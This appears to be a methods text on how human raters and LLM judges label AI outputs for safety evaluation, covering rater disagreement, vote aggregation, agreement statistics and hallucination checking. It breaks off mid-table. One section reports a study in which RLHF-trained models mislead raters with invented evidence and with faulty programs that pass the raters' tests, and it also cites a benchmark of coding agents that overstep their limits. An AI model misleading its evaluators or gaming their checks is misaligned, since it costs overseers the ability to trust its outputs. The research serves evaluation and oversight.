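A majority label doesn't show how close the vote was. The *CASE-Bench* data include every vote, so a reader can tell an 11–10 split from a unanimous verdict. In an 11–10 split on a factual question, such as whether an article names a manufacturer, the ten raters in the minority have probably misread the article, and their labels are errors to remove. But whether a disclosure is acceptable is a matter of judgement, so ten objections out of 21 are worth reporting as a result, and a judge that agrees with the minority has hardly made a mistake.

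In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) set out to preserve this kind of disagreement. They started from conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. In the part of the dataset they describe most fully, 123 raters in the United States each labelled all 350 conversations, answering 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation, politics and policy violations. A single "yes" from a rater counted as a verdict of "unsafe". The researchers removed 19 raters for poor work. Of the remaining 104 raters' verdicts, just over 60% were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and the rest "unsure".

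Aroyo and colleagues recruited raters from different age and ethnic groups to see whether background affected the labels. On one measure of agreement, Latine raters agreed with each other more than other groups did. On two others, White raters agreed significantly more and multiracial raters significantly less, though only 13 multiracial raters remained after the removals. The group that looks most consistent therefore depends on the measure. The researchers also say more work is needed to separate sincere differences of belief from carelessness or poor task design.

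A trust and safety expert also labelled each conversation, and a pool of five experts verified the label. The crowd's majority label differed from the expert label on 34% of the conversations. On 30% of all conversations, the expert label was "unsafe" and the crowd's was "safe", while the reverse happened on only 4%. The researchers aimed for an even mix of safe and unsafe conversations. If half the expert labels were "unsafe", the crowd's majority label had a sensitivity of about 40% and a specificity of about 92%, taking the expert labels as correct.

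Hiring more raters would not close this gap, because a majority vote of 104 raters already averages out individual mistakes. But the experts define the company's rating guidelines, so part of the gap may reflect a difference between company policy and the crowd's norms, without either group being wrong. Researchers have to decide whether they are measuring against the policy or the norms before they can call that 30% missed failures.

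*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren et al., 2026) attributes disagreement among raters to misunderstanding of the task, ambiguity in the policy or a difference in values. Misunderstanding calls for better training, ambiguity for a clearer policy, and a difference in values for a decision about whose view should count. A majority vote does not distinguish between these causes. To tell them apart, the researchers infer each rater's private rules from the rater's labels. A program identifies the concepts in each text, such as a weapon or a chatbot changing the subject, then looks for simple rules that reproduce the labels, such as "unsafe if these two concepts appear together". As a check, the researchers told one LLM annotator to treat weapons as safe and another to treat drugs as safe, and the method recovered the difference.

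In an experiment by Oesterling and colleagues, five LLMs labelled chatbot replies about drugs, weapons and banned substances, and pairs of these LLMs disagreed on 10–20% of items. Citing earlier work, Oesterling and colleagues expect people to disagree more, but they did not measure human disagreement in this experiment.

They did apply the method to the human labels in DICES. Some raters had marked harmless replies as unsafe because the user had said something harmful, although the task was to judge the chatbot's reply. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing, or asked a follow-up question about a harmful topic, neither of which the policy clearly covered. Judgements also differed by age. When a user argued that the Earth was flat, the chatbot eventually replied with kind remarks about nature and asked whether the user had seen Mount Everest. Millennials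 tended to call this unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it. The method had only 350 conversations to learn from, so some of the rules it inferred may be accidents of the data. The examples explain why some raters were stricter than the experts, but the larger gap in DICES came from the crowd being more lenient.

### Recruiting and preparing raters

The kind of label determines whom to hire. For labels based on a social norm, researchers need a broad crowd that resembles the people the system will affect. For labels based on a policy, they need people who have learned the policy. For labels based on facts, they need people who can check those facts. A crowd given the source document could check a news summary, but medical advice could require doctors.

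Researchers should test raters' expertise instead of relying on the skills they report. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?*, Hartmann (2026) had 73 people decide whether "they" in Reddit comments was plural, generic or referred to one specific person. Crowd raters who listed "English language" as a skill on the recruitment platform Prolific scored 68.5%, and those who did not scored 69.0%. A small group of local students, picked for doing well in linguistics classes, scored 80.8%. The students' lead over the crowd was not statistically significant, and "English language" probably did not mean "linguistics" to everyone who ticked the box. A company that recruits "security experts" through a similar box also risks getting raters without the expertise it needs.

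The next step is a pilot, in which a few raters label a small batch and explain their choices. In Hartmann's study, many raters labelled "everyone" as generic even though the instructions listed it as plural. They seem to have followed another part of the instructions, which said that statements about all members of a group were generic. Hartmann has since decided to revise the definitions. The LLMs tended to follow the instructions as written, so their labels were less useful for finding the problem. People can therefore help reveal flaws in the instructions even when they score lower than LLMs. In this study, the best LLM was right 94.5% of the time, and only one person scored higher.

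After the pilot, researchers can write a rubric that specifies what raters should judge and what evidence they should use. It should explain how to judge borderline cases, especially those that divided the pilot raters. For a task like DICES, the rubric would limit judgements to the chatbot's last reply and would state whether changing the subject is an adequate response. It should also include a "cannot tell" option so that raters don't have to guess.

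Candidates then take a qualification quiz, like the one the labelling company's workers had to pass in *A Coin Flip for Safety*. Many of the questions need to contain failures, including subtle ones. If only one question in ten contained a failure, a candidate who marked everything as a pass would score 90%. None of the quiz questions should appear in the main study.

During the study, researchers mix in hidden check items to catch raters who have stopped reading. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) included some chatbot replies written for a different prompt, and raters scored them below the reply shown alongside over 97% of the time. Aroyo and colleagues looked for raters who worked suspiciously fast or gave every conversation the same label. Researchers should set the rules for removing raters beforehand, and should not remove people merely for disagreeing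 with the majority, because on a question about norms that would make raters appear to agree when they don't.

Raters should work independently, and each should see the outputs in a different random order. The questions they are asked can also influence their scores. Hosking and colleagues found that raters who had to check for particular errors gave overall quality scores that followed those errors more closely than did the scores of raters who had not seen the list of errors. It is therefore safer to have different people check for errors and score overall quality.

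In adjudication, an expert decides the label for outputs on which raters disagree. The expert should also check a random sample of the unanimous labels, and should label each output before seeing the raters' votes. Researchers should keep those votes, because the adjudicated label doesn't show that the raters disagreed.

Labour costs are easy to estimate in advance. Raters in the DICES study took a median of two minutes per conversation. At that speed, three raters each labelling 400 outputs would need 40 hours in total. At the £15 an hour Hartmann paid on Prolific, that comes to £600 before platform fees. Payment per item rewards speed, so researchers should base the rate on the time careful raters needed in the pilot. A bonus for correct answers encourages care, but it only works where there is a correct answer. On a question of norms, it would push raters to guess what the majority thinks.

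Raters also need protection from the material. Researchers should warn them what they may see, let them skip items or stop without losing pay, and limit how long they spend on disturbing content. In privacy tests, showing a real leaked record to a crowd leaks it again. Invented records avoid this problem, but if a test needs real ones, a few vetted staff should label them.

### Confident answers

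Attentive, well-paid raters can still miss errors in confident-sounding answers. Hosking and colleagues added hidden instructions that made several models write either cautiously or authoritatively. Crowd raters then marked factual errors and were told to check claims on Google or Wikipedia. The researchers labelled 300 of the outputs themselves to estimate the true error rate. The table excludes refusals.

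| Style of answer | Crowd found a factual error | Researchers found a factual error |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No added instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

A developer who trusted the crowd would conclude that assertive answers were the most accurate of the three styles, but the researchers' labels ranked them least accurate. If the researchers were right and their subset was typical, the crowd caught at most 9% of the errors in assertive answers, compared with at most 57% in cautious ones. The researchers acknowledge that their labels are not strictly unbiased. They also had only about 60 outputs for each style, so the rise from 12.5% to 24.6% could be partly chance, although the gap between 2.2% and 24.6% is too large to explain that way.

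Later evidence supports the same conclusion, though more weakly. Chen and colleagues predicted most human votes from surface features alone, but this may be partly because better answers also tend to be better written.

### Models trained on approval

Developers often train models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards answers that people are likely to approve of. The reward usually comes from a second model trained to imitate human ratings. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether RLHF makes a model more accurate or only more convincing.

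"Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF" used two tasks with known answers. In one, a model answered a question about a long passage and argued for its choice, and 35 experienced readers had three minutes to decide which of two answers was right. In the other, a model wrote a program, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. After RLHF, the share of outputs that raters approved rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the share that was correct barely rose.

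The raters also became worse at spotting wrong outputs. (Wen and colleagues count approval as the positive result, so their "false positives" are missed failures here.) The table covers questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task | Source of the reward | Raters' sensitivity before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions on a passage | Ratings of similar answers | 59% | 35% |
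| Questions on a passage | General chatbot preferences | 53% | 30% |
| Programming | Two simple tests of the program | 70% | 52% |

The raters were diligent. Readers used their full three minutes both times, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's outputs. But those outputs were more likely to pass the checks that people made. The trained model invented more believable evidence for wrong answers, and its faulty programs often passed all the tests that raters wrote. When the researchers instead rewarded actual correctness, the resulting model misled raters far less often.

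The time limit probably made the effect larger. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (units of text a little shorter than words), which would take most people around 15 minutes to read, so the readers had to rely on the model's argument. The models were also small and from 2023, and the programming reward only simulated human approval. The experiment is good evidence that ordinary training can cause the problem, but weak evidence of how large the problem is in current models. A crowd's sensitivity on one version of a model may therefore not hold for the next. A persuasive argument can't sway an automated scorer that only compares the chosen answer with the correct one.

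### Crowd workers who use LLMs

A crowd can't serve as a human comparison if its members pass the work to an LLM. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to summarise medical abstracts. They trained a classifier to recognise LLM-written summaries and checked its results against the workers' keystroke records. They estimated that workers had used an LLM for 33–46% of the 46 summaries.

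*Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023), a larger follow-up, found similar behaviour on Prolific, where workers appeared to have used LLMs for about a third of 168 summaries. The researchers then tried to discourage LLM use among another 720 workers. Asking them directly not to use LLMs, and showing the text as an image so that they could not copy it, cut estimated use from 28% to 16%. Asking workers afterwards whether they had used LLMs was not a reliable check, as only 11 of the 31 identified by the most reliable signs admitted it.

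Both studies concern writing. Workers may be less tempted to use AI for labelling, because clicking a box is already quick, but such use would also be harder to detect, since a label has no writing style to analyse. The figures date from 2023, so they are weak evidence of how common the practice is now that more than a billion people use AI.

Raters who cheat by using an LLM to label outputs would bias a comparison between a crowd and an LLM judge towards agreement. Suppose people and the judge really agree on 80% of outputs. If 30% of the crowd's labels came from the same judge, the measured agreement would rise to 86%. To guard against this, researchers can ask raters to highlight the words that decided each label and add check items that current LLMs are known to get wrong. Where the labels matter most, supervised raters are safer than an anonymous crowd.

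### Combining several labels

Researchers usually combine several raters' labels by majority vote. If each rater is right 75% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a vote of three is right whenever at least two of them are:

$$0.75^3 + 3 \times 0.75^2 \times 0.25 \approx 0.84$$

Five raters together reach 90% accuracy, but the gain over a single rater disappears if they all make the same mistakes. The middle case in the table assumes that half of each rater's errors are on outputs that every rater gets wrong.

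| Number of raters | Independent errors | Half of errors shared | All errors shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 3 | 84% | 83% | 75% |
| 5 | 90% | 85% | 75% |
| 11 | 97% | 87% | 75% |

If raters share half their errors, a majority vote can't exceed 87.5% accuracy, however many raters take part. Real crowds do share errors. The 48 people in Hartmann's majority vote were about 70% accurate on average individually and 86.2% accurate together, with roughly a dozen votes on each comment. Eleven independent raters of that quality would have reached at least 92%. Shared mistakes like the confusion over "everyone" keep a vote below that level.

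Majority voting can also lower sensitivity, because it helps only if each rater catches more than half of the failures. In one of Wen and colleagues' tests, raters caught 35% of failures after the model was trained with RLHF. Three independent raters of that quality would catch only 28% by majority vote, because at least two of them would have to spot the same failure. If a single flag were enough to count an output as a failure, they would catch 73%. But if each rater wrongly flags 10% of acceptable outputs, the single-flag rule would flag 27% of them, compared with 3% under majority voting.

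A majority vote gives careful and careless raters equal weight. In 1979 Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method that weights raters by their estimated errors, without needing to know the right answers. It first treats the majority labels as correct to estimate each rater's sensitivity and specificity, then uses those estimates to calculate the probability that each output is a failure. It then re-estimates the raters' errors, counting an output with a 60% probability of failure as 0.6 of a failure, and repeats both steps until the estimates barely change.

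For one output, let $x_j$ be 1 if rater $j$ flagged it and 0 if not. Write $Se_j$ and $Sp_j$ for that rater's sensitivity and specificity, and $\pi$ for the proportion of outputs that are failures. The probability of seeing these labels on a true failure is

$$F = \prod_j Se_j^{x_j}(1-Se_j)^{1-x_j}$$

and the probability of seeing them on an acceptable output is

$$A = \prod_j (1-Sp_j)^{x_j}Sp_j^{1-x_j}$$

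The probability that the output is a failure is then

$$P(\text{failure}) = \frac{\pi F}{\pi F + (1-\pi)A}$$

Suppose that 20% of outputs are failures. Ana has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, while Ben and Cara each have 60% and 70%. If Ana alone flags an output, a majority vote passes it. The formula gives

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.9 \times 0.4 \times 0.4}{0.2 \times 0.9 \times 0.4 \times 0.4 + 0.8 \times 0.05 \times 0.7 \times 0.7} \approx 0.60$$

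so it is more likely than not a failure. If Ben and Cara flag an output and Ana doesn't, a majority vote counts it as a failure, but the formula puts the probability at about 10%.

The method needs enough labels from each rater to estimate their errors, so it works poorly when hundreds of people label a handful of outputs each. It also assumes that raters' mistakes are independent once the true label is known. If Ben and Cara always mistake plausible fake references for real ones, the method may rate Ana, who keeps contradicting them, as the unreliable one. Including outputs with known labels helps to prevent this, because the estimates then don't depend only on how often the raters agree with each other.

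The method assumes that every output has one true label. When labels rest on a social norm, it would therefore treat a minority with different expectations of privacy as error-prone raters and give their votes less weight. Reporting the share of each group that objected keeps that disagreement visible.

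## Measuring agreement between people and automated judges

Developers usually check an LLM judge by having people label some of the same outputs and reporting how often the judge and the people agree. The same labels can show excellent agreement on one measure and poor agreement on another.

### The main measures

Percentage agreement is the share of outputs that two raters label the same way. It is easy to understand but does not account for chance agreement. Two raters who each flag 10% of outputs at random will agree on 82% of them on average, mostly because both leave an output unflagged.

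Cohen's kappa corrects for this when two raters label the same outputs:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

$P_o$ is the observed agreement, and $P_e$ is the agreement expected if both raters flagged outputs at random, each at their actual rate. If they flag shares $p_1$ and $p_2$ of the outputs, then $P_e = p_1p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)$. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement at chance level, and a negative value means agreement below chance.

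Fleiss' kappa extends chance-corrected agreement to three or more raters. It requires the same number of labels for every output, but different people can label different outputs. Krippendorff's alpha also handles missing labels, so it suits a crowd whose members each label a different number of outputs. It equals one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. On an ordered scale, it can weight a disagreement between 1 and 5 more heavily than one between 1 and 2.

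For numerical scores, researchers often use the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between outputs. ICC(2,1) describes a single rater and ICC(2,k) the average of $k$ raters. The two are related:

$$\text{ICC}(2,k) = \frac{k \times \text{ICC}(2,1)}{1 + (k-1)\times\text{ICC}(2,1)}$$

If nine raters each have a mediocre reliability of 0.5, their average has a reliability of 0.9, so a paper that reports only the reliability of the average makes the individual raters look better than they are. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning in German law, reports both figures as the ceiling for its automated judge's agreement with people. It also reports the average gap between the judge's scores and the human scores, because a judge that marks everything 20 points too high can still correlate perfectly with people.

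### When failures are rare

Suppose two raters each flag five of 100 outputs, and two of those are the same. They agree on the two that both flagged and the 92 that neither flagged, or 94%. By chance they would agree on $0.05^2 + 0.95^2 = 90.5\%$, so

$$\kappa = \frac{0.94 - 0.905}{1 - 0.905} \approx 0.37$$

If each had flagged half the outputs and they had still agreed on 94, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa 0.88. The table adds a third case, in which a person flags five outputs and a judge flags none.

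| | Each flags 5 | Each flags 50 | Person flags 5, judge flags 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both flag | 2 | 47 | 0 |
| Only one flags | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| Neither flags | 92 | 47 | 95 |
| Percentage agreement | 94% | 94% | 95% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.37 | 0.88 | 0 |
| Agreement on positives | 40% | 94% | 0% |
| Agreement on negatives | 97% | 94% | 97% |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.95 |

*Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* calls a low kappa alongside high agreement "highly contradictory", and statisticians know this combination as the kappa paradox. In safety evaluation, though, the low kappa is informative. The first pair flagged eight outputs between them but agreed on only two, which is a poor result if the aim is to find failures.

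In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents that overstep their limits, the judge Gemini-3-Flash had a kappa of 0.85 with human labels on one type of violation, but −0.01 and −0.02 on two rare types. The paper attributes the negative values mainly to rarity and notes that raw agreement was high. But if a judge and a person each flag one output in 100, and not the same one, they agree on 98% of the outputs and have a kappa of −0.01. A negative kappa on rare violations therefore probably means that the judge and the people never flagged the same output.

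Kappa is also unstable when failures are rare. In the first column, kappa would have risen from 0.37 to 0.52 if one rater had flagged just one more of the outputs that the other flagged.

Percentage agreement and kappa can differ widely even when neither label is very rare. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reviewed 13 studies in which judges agreed with experts on 66% to 96% of items, and cites a dataset with 80% agreement but a kappa of 0.59. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 judges and found that kappa was on average 39 points below percentage agreement on one benchmark, MT-Bench, but only 10 points below on another. The paper attributes the large gap to balanced labels, which can't be right, because balanced labels lower chance agreement and so narrow the gap. Its best judge had 85% agreement and a kappa of 0.51, which implies chance agreement of 69%, and that is only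 possible if one label dominates.

### What to report

The most useful thing to publish is the table of counts, from which readers can calculate any measure they like. Researchers should also report agreement on positives and negatives separately. If both raters flag $a$ outputs, only the first flags $b$, only the second flags $c$ and neither flags $d$, then

$$\text{positive agreement} = \frac{2a}{2a+b+c} \qquad \text{negative agreement} = \frac{2d}{2d+b+c}$$

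Gwet's AC1 is an alternative to kappa that depends less on how common failures are. It uses the same formula but estimates chance agreement as $2\pi(1-\pi)$, where $\pi$ is the average share of outputs the two raters flag. Chance agreement in the first column of the table is only 9.5%, so AC1 is 0.93. A safety study should never report AC1 alone, because the highest AC1 in the table, 0.95, belongs to the judge that flags nothing.

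The verbal scales used to label kappa values "moderate" or "substantial" don't apply to AC1. In *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability*, a study of personality disorder diagnoses, one pair of clinicians had a kappa of 0.57 and an AC1 of 0.76 for the same set of ratings. On the usual scale, the first value would be moderate and the second substantial.

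Studies with several criteria should report agreement on each one. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) tested LLM judges on replies to users showing signs of psychosis. The judges' majority vote had an overall kappa of 0.74 with the human consensus, but kappa ranged from 0.34 to 0.97 across criteria. The vote did no better than the best single judge, which had a kappa of 0.75.

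### The Alternative Annotator Test

None of these measures has a natural passing mark. A kappa of 0.6 between a judge and a crowd is poor if the crowd's members reach 0.9 with each other, but about as good as anyone could expect if they reach only 0.6. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes comparing the LLM with individual people instead. The test needs at least three raters and usually 50 to 100 outputs.

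The test leaves out one human rater at a time and compares how well the LLM and that person match the remaining raters. Suppose Ana, Ben and the LLM all flag an output, but Cara does not. When Cara is left out, the LLM wins on this output because it matches both Ana and Ben, while Cara matches neither. When Ana is left out, she and the LLM tie because each matches Ben but not Cara.

Doing this for every output gives two proportions for each person: $\rho_f$, the share of outputs on which the LLM does at least as well as the person, and $\rho_h$, the share on which the person does at least as well as the LLM. Ties count towards both. The LLM beats the person if $\rho_f$ is significantly greater than $\rho_h - \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is an allowance for the LLM being cheaper and quicker. Calderon and colleagues suggest an $\varepsilon$ of 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled non-experts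 and 0.1 for crowd raters.

Suppose that over 100 outputs the LLM does better than Cara on eight, Cara does better on 12, and they tie on 80. The LLM then does at least as well as Cara on 88% of outputs ($\rho_f = 0.88$), and Cara does at least as well as the LLM on 92% ($\rho_h = 0.92$). If Cara is an expert, $\rho_f$ only has to exceed 0.72, which is 0.2 below $\rho_h$, and a paired t-test shows that it does ($p < 0.001$). If Cara is a crowd rater, the threshold is 0.82, and the result is not significant ($p \approx 0.09$). The test repeats this for every rater and corrects for multiple comparisons. The LLM passes if it significantly exceeds the threshold for at least half of the raters.

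Calderon and colleagues tested six LLMs from 2024 on ten datasets. The table shows how many passed with a plain prompt. Two could not process images, so the last two tasks used only four.

| Task | Raters | LLMs that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Relationship between two words | 8 crowd | 2 of 6 |
| Emotional support for queer teenagers | 4 expert | 2 of 6 |
| Comparing chatbot answers (MT-Bench) | 3 expert | 0 of 6 |
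| Framing of climate articles | 4 skilled | 5 of 6 |
| Sentiment in restaurant reviews | 10 crowd | 5 of 6 |
| Star ratings of restaurant reviews | 10 crowd | 6 of 6 |
| Quality of summaries (SummEval) | 3 expert | 0 of 6 |
| Quality of prompts | 13 skilled | 2 of 6 |
| Features of skin lesions | 6 skilled | 2 of 4 |
| Describing abstract shapes | 50 crowd | 1 of 4 |

In total, the LLMs passed 25 of 56 tests. When four worked examples were added to the prompt, two LLMs passed on SummEval, leaving MT-Bench as the only dataset that no LLM passed.

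### What a pass permits

A pass supports using the LLM instead of recruiting another rater of the same kind for the same task. It doesn't show that the LLM is as accurate as people, because the allowance lets it pass even when the human rater is slightly better. The result also doesn't carry over to other tasks, or even to other parts of the same one. In the skin lesion task, every LLM passed on features involving colour but struggled with those involving shape.

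The result also depends on the allowance, $\varepsilon$. When Calderon and colleagues varied it for four LLMs, almost all passed on almost every dataset with $\varepsilon$ above 0.3, and almost none passed with $\varepsilon$ below 0.05. Researchers should therefore choose $\varepsilon$ before seeing the results.

When failures are rare, a useless judge can pass the test. Suppose that five of 100 outputs are failures and three crowd raters each catch all five. A judge that never flags anything does worse than each rater on five outputs and ties on 95, so $\rho_f$ is 0.95 and $\rho_h$ is 1. With an allowance of 0.1, the judge beats all three raters. Something similar happened with SummEval's ratings of consistency, the closest thing to hallucination in the ten datasets. People gave the top score 89% of the time, and the only LLM that passed with a plain prompt was Mistral, which also gave mostly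 top scores. Any study of rare safety failures needs Calderon and colleagues' correction, which gives each label equal total weight. In the 100-output example, it would increase the judge's deficit from five points to 50, and the judge would fail.

The test also requires raters to label many of the same outputs, which members of a large crowd rarely do. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026), a successor by some of the same researchers, removes that requirement. It repeatedly draws three human labels for each output, replaces one with the LLM's, and checks how far Krippendorff's alpha falls. By default, the LLM passes if disagreement (one minus alpha) rises by no more than a tenth. Because alpha corrects for chance agreement, a judge that never flags anything would fail in the example above.

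Omar and colleagues tested 18 LLMs, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and two versions of GPT-5.6, on 20 datasets. The LLMs passed in 71 of 201 pairings when asked to reason step by step, and in 95 when the researchers counted each LLM's best prompt. The second count is somewhat generous because each LLM had several chances to pass. On the DICES chatbot safety conversations, four LLMs passed with their best prompt, but only one of the four passed for every group when the researchers ran the test separately for 13 demographic groups of raters. The other three failed with Latinx raters, so replacing people with one of those three could lose that group's view of what is unsafe.

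### Texts that divide people and LLMs

When a judge and a person disagree, the judge may be wrong, the person may be wrong, or the task may be unclear. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) investigates this by repeating yes-or-no labelling tasks from 14 political science studies, such as whether a text concerns gun control. For each study, 13 LLMs and the paper's three authors labelled the same 100 texts using the same instructions. The authors worked without training or discussion so that they would have no information the LLMs lacked.

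The table gives Krippendorff's alpha, leaving out the oldest LLM, Mistral 7B, which did worse than the others.

| Tasks | People with each other | LLMs with people |
|---|---|---|
| Seven with higher human agreement | 0.61 | 0.47 to 0.64 |
| Seven with lower human agreement | 0.28 | 0.29 to 0.44 |

The LLMs agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other, and both kinds of agreement were lower on the same tasks. LLMs also disagreed with one another more often about texts that divided people. In the first group of tasks, two randomly chosen LLMs gave different labels about 8% of the time when the three people were unanimous and 25% of the time when they were split.

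Unclear instructions caused some of the disagreement. When Nakamura and colleagues rewrote the instructions for one task, alpha among the three people rose from 0.27 to 0.64, and several LLMs reached 0.54 or more. Clearer instructions can't remove every disagreement, because some items have more than one reasonable label. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* points out that researchers often make raters pick only one label, so anyone checking a judge against those ratings can't see which other labels the raters found reasonable.

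The study also had 165 crowd raters label 20 texts each, and they agreed with the three authors less than the LLMs did. This is evidence against assuming that a crowd is a better substitute for careful readers than an LLM. But the authors worked without training, which set a fairly low standard, and they acknowledge that a trained team would probably have agreed more. GPT-5.5, one of the 13 LLMs tested, also helped draft the instructions, which may have made them easier for LLMs to follow. None of the tasks involved hallucination, injection or leakage.

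### Consistent judges that disagree with people

An LLM judge that gives the same score every time can look more dependable than a crowd. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) compared nine human raters with two small LLM judges that run on a local computer. GPT-2, a very small model, wrote 300 answers to 100 questions on facts, mathematics, reasoning, writing and following instructions. Each person scored every answer from 0 to 100, and each judge scored each answer three times.

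| | LLaMA-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers given the same score all three times | 97.3% | 92.3% |
| Correlation with the average human score | 0.28 | 0.34 |
| Average distance from the human score | 27.7 points | 18.6 points |
| Average amount above the human score | 23.0 points | 9.5 points |

The more consistent judge also agreed less with the human raters. On mathematics, the correlation between its scores and theirs was only 0.03. The nine people agreed closely, with an average correlation of 0.97 between pairs, so inconsistency among them can't explain the judge's disagreement with them. But agreement that close is unusual for independent scores on a 100-point scale, and the paper does not explain how the raters were recruited. Both judges date from 2024 and are much weaker than current ones, so the study is weak evidence about how accurate judges are today.

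Comparing judges with each other doesn't settle the matter either. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) had six LLM judges answer six questions about each of 356 chatbot replies. Of these, 300 concerned automated decisions or advice in regulated fields such as finance, and 56 concerned more obvious harms such as violence and crime. The table shows how often pairs of judges agreed on the English replies, with Krippendorff's alpha in brackets.

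| Question | Advice and decisions | Obvious harms |
|---|---|---|
| Did the chatbot refuse? | 99.8% (0.40) | 95.5% (0.90) |
| Is the reply safe? | 73.8% (−0.04) | 92.0% (0.60) |
| Is it helpful? | 90.1% (0.19) | 90.2% (0.78) |
| Does it include warnings? | 82.2% (0.13) | 80.6% (0.52) |
| Does it explain itself? | 77.1% (0.54) | 77.2% (0.52) |
| Is it culturally sensitive? | 85.4% (0.19) | 53.8% (0.03) |

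The judges agreed on the helpfulness of 90% of replies in both groups, but alpha was 0.19 for the advice and 0.78 for the other group. Most of the advice received the same helpfulness label, so much of the agreement there could be due to chance. The low alpha for safety, by contrast, reflects disagreement about what counts as safe. Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled most of the advice unsafe on the grounds that an LLM should not be giving it, while the other judges were more lenient. A written policy could settle whether an LLM should give this advice, but a majority vote among the judges would only override Haiku's labels.

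The researchers also translated the replies into five languages to test whether each judge would give the same label in every language. GPT-4o-Mini gave each reply the same safety label in all six languages, for a consistency of 100%. Its labels were therefore reliable but not necessarily valid, and it had also written the replies it was judging. The study has no human labels, so it can't show which judges were right.

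### Agreement and correctness

An automated judge can agree with people on every output and still miss half the failures. Suppose 20 of 100 outputs are failures and a crowd catches only the 10 obvious ones, with no false alarms. The table compares three judges with the crowd.

| Judge | True sensitivity | Agreement with crowd | Kappa with crowd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches the same ten failures | 50% | 100% | 1.00 |
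| Catches all 20 | 100% | 90% | 0.62 |
| Catches none | 0% | 90% | 0 |

The best judge has a lower kappa than the judge that repeats the crowd's mistakes, and its percentage agreement is no higher than the judge that catches nothing. The Alternative Annotator Test has the same weakness. Calderon and colleagues prove that, for tasks with fixed categories, the ideal LLM under their test always reproduces the raters' majority vote, even when the majority is wrong.

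People and LLMs probably share some errors. The crd raters in Hosking and colleagues' study missed most of the factual errors in assertive answers, and an LLM judge also misled by a confident tone would have agreed with them. LLMs can also share errors with each other, like the jailbreak judges in *A Coin Flip for Safety*. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three LLMs marking 15 Thai bar exam answers had an average kappa of 0.71, compared with 0.47 among three human examiners. The LLMs may have marked more accurately, or they may have shared the same biases.

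An LLM's agreement with people also means little when the people barely agree with each other. In one of Nakamura and colleagues' tasks, recognising emotive rhetoric, the three authors had an alpha of −0.02, so an LLM labelling at random could have matched them. In simulations by Omar and colleagues, an LLM that answered at random began to pass their test once human alpha fell below 0.1. They recommend using the test only when human alpha is at least 0.2, roughly the level found on the DICES conversations.

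Agreement with people is much better evidence that a judge is accurate when the people are known to be accurate themselves. Omar and colleagues could check this on photographs with known contents, which the average person identified correctly 94% of the time. Eight of the nine combinations of LLM and prompt that were at least as accurate as people passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did. Recognising a cat or a truck in a photograph is easier than spotting an invented citation, so safety researchers should find out how many known failures their raters catch before using them to approve a judge.

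## Detecting hallucination

To call a statement false, a rater has to check it against a reference such as a source document, a search result or their own memory. When studies compare people with automated checkers, the results therefore depend partly on what each could look up and how long each spent looking. An answer can mix true and false statements, so careful studies split it into claims and check each one separately.

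### Checking an answer claim by claim

Suppose someone asks a chatbot about the library in Harwick, an invented town, and it replies, "Ellen Marsh designed the library, which opened in 1974 and was the first in the county to lend computers (Doyle, 1998)."

The first step is to split the reply into claims. This one makes four: Marsh designed the library, it opened in 1974, it was the first to lend computers, and Doyle published a work about it in 1998. A crowd rater in a hurry may judge the sentence as a whole, and an expert rater may check only the claim that looks doubtful. A program can split thousands of answers into claims, but it may miss something that an answer takes for granted. In an example from *Halluscoring 2026* (Alansari, Bouchekif and colleagues, 2026), a model was asked in which year the poet Nizar Qabbani graduated from Cairo University, and it answered 1945. Qabbani did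 graduate that year, but from the University of Damascus. The reference label is "hallucinated", but a checker that tested only the date would have passed the answer.

The rater then looks for evidence. A crowd rater will probably use a general web search and may stop at the first relevant page. An expert knows better sources but may rely on memory instead. A program can query several databases in seconds but can't easily check anything that isn't online. In the Harwick example, the council's records credit Marsh and give the opening date as 1971. Doyle's book, which exists only on paper, says that the library lent computers but not that it was the first to do so.

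Finally, the rater marks each claim as supported, contradicted or unverifiable. The three raters might produce these labels:

| Claim | Correct label | Crowd rater | Expert rater | Automated checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marsh designed the library | Supported | Supported | Supported | Supported |
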